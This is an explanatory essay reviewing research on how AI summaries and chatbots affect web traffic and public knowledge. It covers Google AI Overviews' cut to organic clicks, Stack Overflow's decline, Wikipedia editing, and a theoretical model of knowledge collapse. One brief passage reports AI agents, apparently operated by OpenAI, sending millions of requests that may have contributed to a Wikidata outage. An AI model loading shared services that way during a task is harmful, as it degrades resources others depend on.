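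In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided this problem by choosing at random who would see the summaries. In January 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and they installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, the results they saw and their clicks. Agarwal and Sen also used the extension to exclude anyone who, in the previous 20 days, had made fewer than 10 visits to Google, visited fewer than 25 sites or been active on fewer than 10 days.

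That left 1,065 people, whom the extension followed for two weeks in three randomly assigned groups:

- The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual.
- For 374 people, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space.
- For the remaining 295, it sent every search to AI Mode.

More than 95% of the people in the control and hidden-summary groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so it is very unlikely that the extra clicks came from people guessing what the researchers were looking for.

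To compare these two groups, Agarwal and Sen estimate a simple equation for each search *s* by person *i*:

Yᵢₛ = γ + βTᵢ + εᵢₛ

Y is the outcome, such as the number of clicks. T is 1 if the extension hid summaries from that person and 0 if it didn't. γ is the control group's average outcome, β is the difference that hiding the summaries makes, and ε is everything else that affects the search. Because T was random, the two groups should be alike in other respects, and β measures the effect of the summaries themselves.

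The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an Overview to someone in the group whose Overviews were hidden, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search with and without an Overview. They found the following averages across 70,132 searches.

| Type of search | Outcome | Control group | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers an Overview | Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
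| Triggers an Overview | Searches with no organic click | 72% | 54% |
| Triggers an Overview | Sponsored clicks per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| No Overview | Organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| No Overview | Searches with no organic click | 50% | 47% |
| No Overview | Sponsored clicks per search | 0.05 | 0.06 |

When Google showed an Overview, people made 38% fewer organic clicks, which are clicks on unpaid links to outside sites, including the links inside the Overview. Zero-click searches, in which the person opens no outside site, became a third more common. On searches that triggered no Overview, the extension had nothing to hide, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

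The links inside the summaries did little to make up for the loss. Agarwal and Sen report in ProMarket that these links accounted for only about 8% of all clicks.

### Ten clicks in a hundred searches

The 38% applies only to searches that have an Overview. To get the loss across all searches, multiply the share with an Overview by the clicks lost on each one:

0.42 × 0.23 × 100 ≈ 10 clicks per 100 searches

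Without Overviews, those 100 searches would have produced about 63 organic clicks, so the summaries reduce the organic traffic Google sends by roughly 15%. The totals for each participant imply a similar loss of about 13%. People in the control group who stayed for the full two weeks each made about 98 searches and 51 organic clicks, and hiding the summaries added 7.6 clicks on searches of the affected kind.

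An average website would therefore probably lose less than 38% of its visitors from Google, though a site that mainly answers the kinds of questions that trigger Overviews might well lose that much. The average loss will grow if Overviews spread. If they appeared on 67% of searches, and each new Overview displaced as many clicks as the present ones do, the loss would be about 15 clicks per 100. New Overviews might displace fewer clicks, since Google presumably began with the searches that a summary answers best.

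Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June. The abstract for a later seminar, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), gives a 39.8% fall in clicks and a 34.5% rise in zero-click searches. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, the revised paper reports 0.37 clicks per search with an Overview and 0.62 without, and finds Overviews on 41% of searches. Across all searches, the loss is still about 10 clicks per 100.

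Some accounts misreport the headline decrease as an increase. The marketing blog Karooya, for example, writes that hiding the summaries increased organic clicks by 39.8%. The increase from 0.37 to 0.62 is actually about 68%, because the 40% figure measures the fall from 0.62 to 0.37. Using Karooya's figure to estimate what websites would regain if Overviews disappeared would therefore give a result that is much too low.

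The lost clicks came mostly from people trying to find something out, as with the question about lawn weeds. In the June revision, these informational searches made up 71% of the total, and hiding the summary added an average of 0.26 clicks per search. The revision finds no clear effect for people trying to buy something or reach a particular website, such as the gardening magazine's, though it had fewer of those searches to analyze.

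The highest-ranked sites lost the most clicks. When an Overview appeared above all the other results, clicks per search fell from 0.23 to 0.12 for the top site, from 0.09 to 0.04 for the second, and from 0.05 to 0.02 for the third. The lower-ranked sites, however, lost at least as large a share of their clicks.

### Whether searchers gained anything

The lost visits could be justified if Overviews made search much better, since a person who leaves without clicking may have found what they came for. Agarwal and Sen surveyed participants at the end of the two weeks and found practically identical scores in the control and hidden-summary groups for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it.

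*AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, a plain-language account from the business school where Agarwal works, goes further and concludes that Overviews did not improve the search experience. A survey can't quite support that conclusion, because people may not remember small conveniences two weeks later, as Agarwal acknowledges in an interview with Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*. Ten seconds saved by an Overview would probably not show up in such a survey, but the seconds would add up across more than two billion users.

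But the survey did detect a large drop in satisfaction with search among people whom the extension sent to AI Mode, who rated it more than a point lower on a five-point scale. So if Overviews help the average searcher, they probably help only a little. Recorded search times would be better evidence than people's memories. Before the trial, Agarwal and Sen listed time spent on the search page among their main outcomes in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*.

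### How far the result carries

The participants were paid volunteers who agreed to let researchers watch them browse, so they may not search as other people do. Overviews reduced clicks more among participants who felt comfortable with AI tools. If the volunteers were more comfortable with AI than most people are, the experiment overstates the effect on the public. But overviews also reduced clicks more among people over 37, and the participants, whose average age was about 38, were younger than American adults in general, which would make the estimate too low. It's hard to say which bias is larger.

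The experiment also covers only desktop computers in the United States. On a phone, an Overview can fill the screen and hide every other result, so the effect there could be larger.

Sample size is less of a worry. Agarwal and Sen had planned for about 1,500 participants and got 1,065, but they had calculated that about 125 per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points. The finding that Overviews don't change how often people search is much less precise. People in the hidden-summary group made five fewer searches on average over the two weeks, with a margin of error of about 17 in either direction. Overviews might therefore encourage a fair amount of extra searching that this experiment couldn't detect. Even if they do, participants' total clicks on affected searches still clearly fell.

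The first phase lasted two weeks, which is a short time to observe a habit. The researchers then swapped the groups, so that people who had been seeing Overviews stopped seeing them and the others started. About 60% of participants had kept the extension, and the results were consistent with those of the first two weeks. Sen told Seufert that the effect could still change in either direction, since people may learn to scroll past the summaries or may come to rely on them more as Google moves towards AI Mode.

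The evidence on AI Mode is weak. Participants who stayed in that group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group across all searches. The true gap may be wider, because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, no matter how many questions it contained. But many people uninstalled the extension or found a way around it. Those who stayed presumably disliked AI Mode less than those who left, and they may also differ in how readily they click. The extension also imposed AI Mode on every search, even when someone only wanted to reach a familiar website. People who choose AI Mode for a complicated question might behave quite differently.

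### What the traffic figures add

The best-known earlier evidence is Pew's study of Americans' searches in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Fortune (2025) wrote that 8% of users clicked, but Pew counted visits, and one person may make hundreds.

Google dismissed Pew's study as resting on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. Pew did not randomise anything, so its comparison could reflect the kinds of question that trigger Overviews rather than the Overviews themselves. Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives some idea of how serious this problem is. A comparison within their control group alone, similar to the one Pew made, shows 0.38 clicks per search with an Overview and 0.63 without, which suggests a fall of 40%. The randomised comparison gives 38%, so the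 simpler method would have been almost right in that sample.

The two studies differ more on how often people click at all. In the experiment's control group, 28% of searches with an Overview led to an organic click, compared with Pew's 8%. The studies counted different things, and Agarwal and Sen left out people who rarely use Google. The proportional drops in clicks are easier to compare, and both are large.

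Firms that sell search-marketing services report larger losses. PPC Land reports that Ahrefs put the loss of clicks for top-ranking pages at 34.5% in April 2025 and 58% in February 2026. Seer Interactive studied 42 of its client organisations and found that the share of people who clicked on an organic result fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025 on searches with Overviews. But clicks on paid results fell by 68% in the same data. The experiment found no effect on sponsored clicks, although these were rare, so something other than Overviews was probably reducing clicks to Seer's clients' sites.

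Wikipedia, one of the sites that Overviews cite most often, has also lost readers. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs it, reported that human page views over the previous few months were roughly 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The Foundation calculated this after identifying a surge of bots that its systems had mistaken for people. It blamed the decline on both generative AI and social media. Losing readers could also leave Wikipedia with fewer volunteer editors, since it finds them among its readers.

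To isolate the effect of Overviews on Wikipedia, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) compared traffic to English articles with traffic to the corresponding articles in other languages, which Overviews presumably did not yet affect. If there is a worldwide shift to video apps, articles in every language should lose readers, so only an extra fall in English would point to Overviews. Agarwal and Sen find this design compelling but note that something else might have affected English traffic at the same time. For instance, ChatGPT may have spread faster among English speakers.

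By mid-2025, the news industry as a whole had not suffered the collapse that many publishers feared. The Reuters Institute cited figures from Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for publishers, which suggested that the damage was limited to some publishers and some kinds of content. This fits an average loss of 10 clicks per 100 searches that falls mostly on informational pages. A site full of how-to articles could lose much of its traffic while a newspaper that covers breaking news loses very little. Overviews have probably become much more common since then, so the industry figures may have worsened.

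Small publishers may lose more readers than large ones, but the experiment can't establish this because a thousand people produce too few clicks to compare sites of different sizes. Sen told Seufert that smaller outlets could lose the most, partly because Google has signed licensing deals with only about 20 major ones. Large publishers also have more readers who come directly to their sites or apps, while a hobbyist's page about clover may get nearly all its visitors from search.

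Links in assistants have so far brought publishers little traffic. In the 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked, 4% of people said they always or often click through to the original source when they get news from an assistant, against 19% for search and 17% for social media. Only 9% of people in those countries use assistants for news at all, so close to half of those users say they click through regularly, though people tend to overstate such habits. Users of assistants are also more likely than users of search or social media to say they click to verify the news or learn about its source.

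### Google's reply

Google says that the total number of clicks it sends to websites has stayed roughly stable and that the clicks have become more valuable. PPC Land reports that Liz Reid, who runs Google's search products, has called them "higher-quality clicks". Another executive, Nick Fox, said in May 2025 that the web was thriving.

Stable totals are compatible with the experiment. Agarwal and Sen compare clicks with and without Overviews over the same period, while Google compares this year with last year. If Overviews remove 13% to 15% of clicks but people search 15% to 20% more than they used to, the total stays about the same. Some of that growth could be due to Overviews. Websites would still get fewer visits from the same searches than they used to, and a constant total could hide large gains for some sites and large losses for others.

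The claim about quality conflicts with the evidence. If Overviews mainly eliminated careless clicks, the remaining clicks should show more engagement on average than clicks by people who see no Overviews. The June revision tests this with three measures: how long people stayed on the site, how often they pressed the back button to return to Google, and how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything. PPC Land reports no meaningful difference on any of them. These are crude measures of value, however, because a site that sells subscriptions or products needs visitors who buy. The extension did not measure purchases, and Google may have purchase data that support its view.

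Google could settle most of this by publishing figures it almost certainly has. The most useful would be monthly counts of searches and of organic clicks to sites Google doesn't own (which excludes YouTube), from before May 2024 to the present, separated by country, by device and by whether an Overview appeared. A breakdown by the size of the receiving site would show whether small publishers are losing more. Google could also repeat the experiment on millions of people, including phone users, by switching Overviews off for a small random share of them. Agarwal assumes it has already done this internally. Publishers' visitor logs are a partial substitute, but they can't show how many people saw a summary and didn't click through.

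### When one firm owns both the search page and the summary

Google decides where AI Overviews appear on the page, and their position seems to matter a great deal to how many clicks websites lose. A hundred competing search engines with the same summaries in the same place would presumably reduce clicks per search by about as much as Google does. When the Overview came first on the page, people made 0.32 organic clicks per search, against 0.60 with the summary hidden. When it appeared lower down, hiding it made almost no difference (0.68 clicks against 0.69). More than 80% of Overviews came first. Agarwal and Sen caution that Google doesn't place Overviews at random, so searches with a lower Overview may be ones where people click more and need the summary less. Measuring how much of the difference is due to position would require moving the same summaries up and down the page.

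Google has little financial reason to move its AI Overviews lower on the page. In the experiment, Overviews had no detectable effect on clicks on Google's advertisements, so the loss falls on websites rather than on Google's main source of revenue. Agarwal suggests that Google could place summaries lower or ask people whether they want to see one, but doubts that it will do either unless regulators require it.

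Competition might not push Google to drop its AI summaries either. Seufert argues that Google introduced Overviews because ChatGPT threatened its search business, which would make them partly a product of competition. And if most people hardly notice when the summaries disappear, a rival search engine can't expect to win many users by leaving them out. The choice is then left largely to whoever runs the search page.

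Because Google dominates search, the design of its results page determines how many visitors most websites lose to AI answers. If there were many search engines, some might put links first, perhaps in exchange for better terms from publishers, and a site that lost visitors from one could still get them from another.

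## Are people contributing less to public knowledge?

Public knowledge suffers when fewer people write new pages, correct old ones or pay others to do so. Losing readers does not by itself remove a website's existing pages. Researchers can track programmers' questions and answers, Wikipedia edits, news reporting and scientific papers. The evidence is strongest for programming, which ChatGPT could help with from its release.

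### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers post questions and other programmers answer them for free. Anyone can read the exchange, so the solution to an obscure error message may help thousands of people who never posted.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with posts on four similar sites whose users had less reason to switch to ChatGPT. Two of the sites served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two covered university and research mathematics, which early versions of ChatGPT did badly. For platform *p* in week *t*, the model is

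log(Postsₚₜ) = αₚ + λₜ + β × Treatedₚₜ + εₚₜ

α allows for each site's usual size, and λ for weeks that are busy or quiet everywhere. Treated is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much further Stack Overflow fell than the other sites. The estimate of β was −0.163, an average fall of 15% (1 − e^−0.163) over the first six months. The effect grew to about 25% by the end of April 2023.

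This is causal evidence, but it relies on the other sites to show what would have happened on Stack Overflow without ChatGPT. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that the estimate includes anything else that affected Stack Overflow alone. The estimate could also understate ChatGPT's effect, because some Russian and Chinese programmers used it anyway. For questions without answers, the estimated fall was only 10%, and the statistical evidence for it was weak.

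The losses have since become much larger. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.3 million questions about 30 programming languages. By November 2025, the number of new questions was about 80% below the pre-ChatGPT trend. The study has no comparison sites, so it shows only a correlation. Suitable comparison sites would now be hard to find because AI models have improved at mathematics and spread to Russia and China.

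### Was Stack Overflow declining anyway?

Stack Overflow was shrinking long before ChatGPT. Weekly posts fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, roughly 7,000 a year. They then fell to about 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release, a drop that would have taken nearly three years at the earlier rate. The earlier decline can't explain such a sudden drop, though Stack Overflow would probably have kept losing posts without AI.

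Disputes over how the company ran Stack Overflow may also have driven people away. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) describes a strike by moderators over unclear AI policies, and protests in 2024 over a partnership with OpenAI. The strike began in June 2023, just after the period del Rio-Chanona and colleagues studied, so it can't account for their result. The site banned AI-written posts within a week of ChatGPT's release, and that ban is harder to rule out as a cause. Some users complained that the site had wrongly deleted their answers under such rules. But the site would have had to make this mistake on an enormous scale to remove a quarter of all posts.

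The early evidence suggested that Stack Overflow was not losing only easy questions, which would have mattered less. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no change in the votes that posts received, and expert users cut their posting by about 15%, compared with 8% for first-time users.

Han and colleagues find a large shift toward harder questions. They used an AI model to rate a sample of 54,600 questions about the Python language, after checking its ratings against those of human judges. Basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from roughly 15% to 54%. The basic questions disappeared mainly from popular topics, where AI models had plenty of material to learn from.

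Those percentages are shares of a much smaller total. If the old trend predicted 100 questions and only 20 arrived, the number of basic questions would have fallen from about 33 to 1, and advanced ones from about 15 to 11. This calculation is rough because it applies the average loss across 30 languages to Python, which probably lost more. But it suggests that people are posting fewer hard questions too, even though hard questions now make up most of the total.

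People who still post may have to wait longer for help. On Stack Overflow's sister site about Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 hours to 12.83 hours between 2022 and 2025, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). Questions there fell from 8,316 a year to 873, although a slump in the cryptocurrency market could explain much of that. AI models may also have written some of the remaining posts. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) searches Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, for wording typical of AI models.

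### Reddit's advice forums held up

Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 Reddit communities that give factual advice on subjects such as law and personal finance with 90 hobby communities, where people mostly share projects and photographs. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The margin of error allowed for a fall of at most 3.4%.

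They then repeated the comparison for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when its true effect had to be zero. Communities for idle curiosity, such as one that explains things as if to a five-year-old, lost 18% of their posts after the release, relative to the hobby groups. But they had already been losing about 18% a year, so the later figure alone would have made AI look responsible for a decline that began before it.

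The same check makes the main result look less precise. With the earlier dates, estimates for the advice communities ranged from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 10%. The study could therefore have missed a real fall of 5%, but not a collapse like Stack Overflow's. Ibrahim and Zaki also used software that detects AI-written text to see whether AI-written posts had replaced human ones. They estimate that the AI-written share of posts grew only two or three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones.

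The contrast suggests that people stop asking in public when an assistant gives good answers and they don't much care who is answering. Early ChatGPT could correct code, and the programmer could run it to see whether it worked. Someone with a legal problem can't check an answer so easily, and may want to hear from people who have had the same problem.

Programmers also discuss one another's work on GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing code. *Coding Alone?* (Jiang, 2026) followed about 38,000 freelance developers from 2019 to 2025. At first, a developer who produced more code in a quarter also tended to review and comment on more of other people's work. That association weakened by about 44% after mid-2022. Among 237 developers surveyed, the timing of the change matched when they said they had started using AI. This evidence is correlational, and it doesn't necessarily mean that public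 discussion fell, since developers may have produced more code with AI while commenting as much as before.

### Wikipedia was already losing editors

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Global Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the number of active editors across its projects is still falling, with particularly steep drops in new accounts, though there was some growth on Commons, its media library, and Wikidata, its database. The Foundation links the losses to AI tools, which leave Wikipedia with fewer readers to recruit as editors.

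The recent decline in contributions coincides with the spread of AI chatbots, but editing on English Wikipedia had already peaked around 2007. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 25 years of the site's history and finds a long decline in both editors and newcomers, while the busiest 1% of editors have taken on a growing share of most kinds of work. Recent drops in new accounts may also look worse than they are, because people created unusually many accounts during the pandemic (Wikimedia Foundation, *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic*, 2026).

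Reeves and colleagues found some brief disruption after ChatGPT's release. For example, the number of people editing policy pages fell by 13% relative to the number editing articles. They found almost no lasting change, but they used article editing as the baseline. If ChatGPT had reduced work on articles and on policy pages equally, their method would have missed the decline.

Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, came closer to isolating the effect on articles. They asked GPT-3.5, the model most ChatGPT users had in 2023, to write its own versions of 2,206 popular and fairly new Wikipedia articles. They measured how closely each version matched the original, then compared the better-matched half with the rest. If people were using ChatGPT instead of Wikipedia, the articles it imitated better should have suffered more.

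The articles that ChatGPT could imitate lost readers relative to the others. In their first six months they also received about seven fewer edits a month than the others, but this difference could be due to chance, and there was hardly any difference among articles older than ten months. The gap opened because the other articles gained edits after ChatGPT's release, while edits to the ones it could imitate barely changed. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so it would have done badly at imitating articles about later events, and those articles may have attracted more editing for reasons unrelated to AI.

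According to Lyu and colleagues, *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) looked at several languages and found no significant overall drop in activity either. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) summarizes the research as showing muted effects on editing. The link between AI and the loss of Wikipedia's editors is therefore a weak correlation. Lyu and colleagues warn that editors may react more slowly than readers, so a larger effect could still appear.

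### Newsroom cuts and lost traffic

News organisations pay most of the people who contribute to them, so a loss of income can reduce what they produce. In May 2025 Business Insider cut about 21% of its staff. Its chief executive, Barbara Peng, told employees the company had to be able to withstand sharp falls in traffic that it couldn't control. In the same message she announced a new events business and encouraged all staff to use AI. Search traffic was evidently one of her concerns, but an outsider can't tell how many jobs would have survived without AI summaries.

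AI summaries cause reporters to lose jobs only if the summaries reduce visits to news sites, the lost visits reduce revenue, and managers respond by cutting reporters instead of something else. The experiment that hid Google's summaries is good evidence that they reduce visits. The later steps are plausible, but newspapers had been cutting jobs for years before AI summaries appeared. Newsroom employment at American newspapers fell by more than half between 2008 and 2020, according to Pew Research Center.

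In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) give an economic reason to expect further damage. Knowledge was already hard to sell, but the effort of finding and digesting it gave its producers some protection. AI removes much of that effort, which makes published information more useful without paying its producers more. Vincent and colleagues expect firms that can process information on a large scale to capture most of the gain. However, this is a position paper and does not measure job losses.

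Companies' claims that they lost reporters because of AI are unproven, and executives may prefer to blame Google rather than their own decisions. A better test would compare newsrooms that depended on search with similar ones that relied on subscribers, counting the reporters and original stories at each before and after Google introduced AI Overviews.

### Science has more papers than it can check

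In science, the worry is that people are submitting too much. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) treats the scientific literature as a shared resource that researchers build through peer production, the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's term for work that many people choose for themselves, without direction from managers or market prices. Peer production needs gatekeepers, such as journal editors and reviewers or the maintainers of open-source software, to accept good contributions and reject bad ones.

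AI has made it easy to produce something that looks like a contribution, but checking it still takes an expert's time. Williams cites a count of more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles published in 2025. He also describes invented references in otherwise genuine papers and large numbers of poor-quality changes sent to software maintainers. The preprint server arXiv has restricted review articles in computer science and limited how often people can submit.

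English Wikipedia's editors banned most AI-written text in March 2026 after long arguments. Diff's *AI and the Future of Wikimedia* (2026) notes that the policy still lets editors use AI for basic copyediting of their own writing, and for translation if a person checks the result.

These rules are good evidence that gatekeepers consider the burden serious. They don't measure how many hours reviewers have lost or how many good papers now wait longer. Companies were also selling fake papers before ChatGPT existed, so the correlation between AI and the number of bad articles doesn't prove that AI is the cause. More AI suppliers wouldn't solve the problem, since people could use any supplier's model to write worthless papers.

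Williams's argument about ownership depends more on who supplies AI. Between about 1600 and 1800, English landowners enclosed common land as private property, and villagers lost their rights to graze animals and collect firewood there. Williams believes AI makes something similar possible for knowledge. AI companies train their models on work that other people shared, and hope to earn trillions of dollars from it. He estimates that the people who made that work will receive in the low billions, mostly from Anthropic's settlement of about $1.5 billion with book authors.

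The comparison is weak because anyone can still read a scientific paper after a company has trained a model on it, whereas a villager couldn't graze a cow on land that someone had fenced off. Williams accepts that, on a limited view, AI leaves the existing commons untouched. His argument therefore depends on a further claim that AI will break up the communities that maintain and add to the commons. He argues that worthless submissions already discourage the people who do this work, and that companies have a financial incentive to go further. He also acknowledges that AI has contributed useful research, including new mathematical results. He gives no evidence that scientists are contributing less, so his prediction of enclosure is an assertion. Contributors have left Stack Overflow, which makes it a closer example of what he fears.

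### Closing the web to crawlers

Some people still publish but try to stop AI companies from collecting their work. A website can use a public file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, programs that automatically copy web pages, which parts of the site to avoid. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits AI training data, examined about 14,000 sites. In one year, sites used these files to close off at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training dataset, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

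Restrictions have probably spread since then. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. The cost of serving bots is one reason to block them. Diff's *Wikimedia and the new knowledge loop* (2026) reports that bot activity on Wikipedia rose 50% in 2025. More recently, the Wikimedia Foundation said that AI agents it believes OpenAI operated had sent millions of requests that may have contributed to a partial outage of Wikidata's query service.

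Restrictions aimed at AI companies can also shut out other people. Common Crawl is a non-profit that copies much of the web and gives the copies away. AI developers train on these copies, and academics use them to study language and the web itself. When a site blocks Common Crawl to avoid AI training, academics lose access to those copies too. In August 2025 Reddit said it would stop the Internet Archive from saving most of its pages, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive. If Reddit deletes those discussions, historians may be unable to read them.

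Large AI companies can cope with access restrictions more easily. They may have copied a site before the restrictions began, and they can afford to pay for access. Google has a further advantage, since a publisher that blocks its search crawler disappears from Google's results. New developers and universities have none of these advantages, so restrictions that publishers adopt to resist the largest AI companies may protect those companies from competition.

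### From public answers to private records

When a programmer asks a question on Stack Overflow, the answers, corrections and votes stay where others can find them. If the programmer asks ChatGPT instead, OpenAI receives the question and often learns whether the answer worked, because the programmer returns with another error message. Others with the same problem can't look up the exchange and have to ask again.

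Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe this as a shift of knowledge from public to private hands. They warn that it could strengthen the leading AI company, which can learn from its users' conversations while its competitors have less new public data to use. People would post fewer public answers however many companies supplied assistants, but in a more concentrated market the leading company would have a larger share of the private conversations to learn from.

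Most chats with AI assistants probably don't replace a public post, because people ask assistants about things they would consider too trivial, embarrassing or confidential for a forum. The fall in posts on Stack Overflow is therefore a better guide to the loss of public contributions than the number of conversations with ChatGPT.

AI companies have returned little of this material to the public. Anthropic publishes statistics on the tasks people use Claude for, and OpenAI worked with economists on a similar study of ChatGPT in 2025. These help researchers, but a programmer can't use them to fix a bug. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, has gone further with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. The institute collected them by giving people free access to ChatGPT's models if they agreed to share what they wrote. The collection is tiny compared with what OpenAI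 holds, and nobody has organised it as a reference work.

Privacy is a good reason not to publish every chat with an AI. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an option that let search engines find shared chats, after personal conversations appeared in Google's results. A company could instead publish selected technical answers with users' permission, after removing personal details, and let other people correct them. Vincent and colleagues want users to bargain collectively over such records, as journalists and researchers might over their work. OpenAI's partnership with Stack Overflow moves knowledge in the opposite direction, from answers on the public site into OpenAI's models.

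## Could public knowledge shrink over the long run?

ChatGPT is about four years old, so every measured decline in contributions covers too short a period to show whether the losses will stop, continue or reverse. Theoretical models can't predict this either, but they can show which conditions lead to each outcome, and therefore what researchers should measure.

Data covering a short period can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose people add 100 units of knowledge a year to a public stock, and 10% of the stock becomes outdated each year. The stock settles at 1,000 units, where the yearly loss is also 100. If AI then diverts 40% of contributions into private chats, people add only 60 units a year and the stock eventually settles at 600.

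The stock falls slowly. After three years it is still about 892 units, so only about a quarter of the eventual loss has happened. Someone who measured the stock at that point would underestimate the damage, but they would overestimate it if they instead measured contributions, saw a 40% drop and assumed the drop would continue.

The stock in this example never approaches zero, because the yearly loss shrinks as the stock does. It would collapse only if its decline led people to contribute even less.

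### Knowledge as a by-product

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) propose such a feedback loop in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. All three work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper is purely theoretical, and they released it in February 2026 as a working paper, without peer review.

They assume that a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as which herbicides kill clover but spare grass. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as how much shade a particular lawn gets. Someone who spends an afternoon studying their own weeds learns some of both, and what they learn about weeds in general can help other gardeners. But they do it for their own lawn, so the benefit to others doesn't affect how hard they try.

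AI enters the model as advice about the particular case. As the advice improves, people gain less from working things out for themselves, so they make less effort and the by-product shrinks too. The main quantities are:

- *X*, the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precise the public's beliefs are
- *e*, the effort each person puts into learning, which costs them *e*^α/α, with α greater than 1
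- *I*, the size of the community that pools what its members learn
- *τ*, the accuracy of the AI's personal advice
- *Σ*², the amount the world changes from one period to the next, which makes old knowledge less accurate

The stock changes according to

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λIeₜ) + Σ²

where λ is the general knowledge that one unit of effort yields. Effort adds to the stock, and change in the world then removes part of it.

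People choose how much effort to make by weighing it against how much it improves their own decisions. Accurate AI advice reduces that improvement. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, so a shortage of general knowledge reduces it too. For example, a doctor may observe a patient's symptoms closely but be unable to treat a disease that nobody understands. When general knowledge shrinks, people therefore make less effort, which shrinks general knowledge further.

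Whether this spiral can end in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, ε = 1/(α − 1), which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its payoff falls by 1%. Collapse is a stable outcome if ε is above 4.

The number 4 comes from what happens when the stock is already very small. If such a stock halves, a quarter of the previous effort is enough to maintain it. But the payoff to effort also falls, by about 29%, and people cut their effort in response:

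| Elasticity | Effort people choose after the stock halves | Effort needed to maintain the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 of previous level | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

If the elasticity is 2, people do more than enough for the stock to recover, but if it is 6, they do too little and the stock shrinks towards zero.

Below the threshold, more accurate AI advice still lowers the long-run level of general knowledge, but society doesn't get stuck at zero. Above the threshold, society can end up with either a large stock of general knowledge or none, depending on how much it starts with. As the advice gets more accurate, society needs a larger starting stock to avoid collapse. Beyond a critical accuracy, the stock falls to zero no matter how large it was at the start.

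In the model, more accurate AI advice benefits people up to a point, after which the loss of general knowledge outweighs the gain. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator who makes AI advice less precise, and who may first suppress it entirely while the stock of general knowledge recovers. The regulator would have little room for error, because in a very large community the best level of accuracy approaches a fraction 1/α of the critical level, and that fraction is above 80% whenever ε is above 4.

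Better sharing of what people learn, by contrast, always helps in the basic model. It makes each person's effort more useful to others and lets society tolerate more accurate AI.

The fall to zero depends on the assumption that context-specific knowledge is worthless on its own. If it had even a little value, people would keep making some effort after general knowledge had gone, and that effort would start to rebuild general knowledge as a by-product. Society could still get stuck with much less knowledge than before, but it would have some.

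### An elasticity nobody has measured

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reject the claim, which soon appeared on social media, that the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues proved AI would destroy human knowledge. They do agree that people will contribute too little if they ignore the benefit to others. Their most important objection is that collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure.

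An elasticity of 4 means that a 10% fall in the payoff to effort cuts effort by about a third. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that doctors, lawyers or engineers would react so strongly, since licences, legal liability and reputation give them other reasons to keep learning. Volunteers who answer strangers' programming questions have fewer such reasons, so the elasticity probably varies widely between fields.

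The early drop of about 25% in Stack Overflow posts isn't enough to determine the elasticity, because nobody knows how much ChatGPT changed the payoff to working on a programming problem. The elasticity was about 1 if the payoff fell by 25%, but about 4 if it fell by only 7%. Posts are also only a rough measure of effort.

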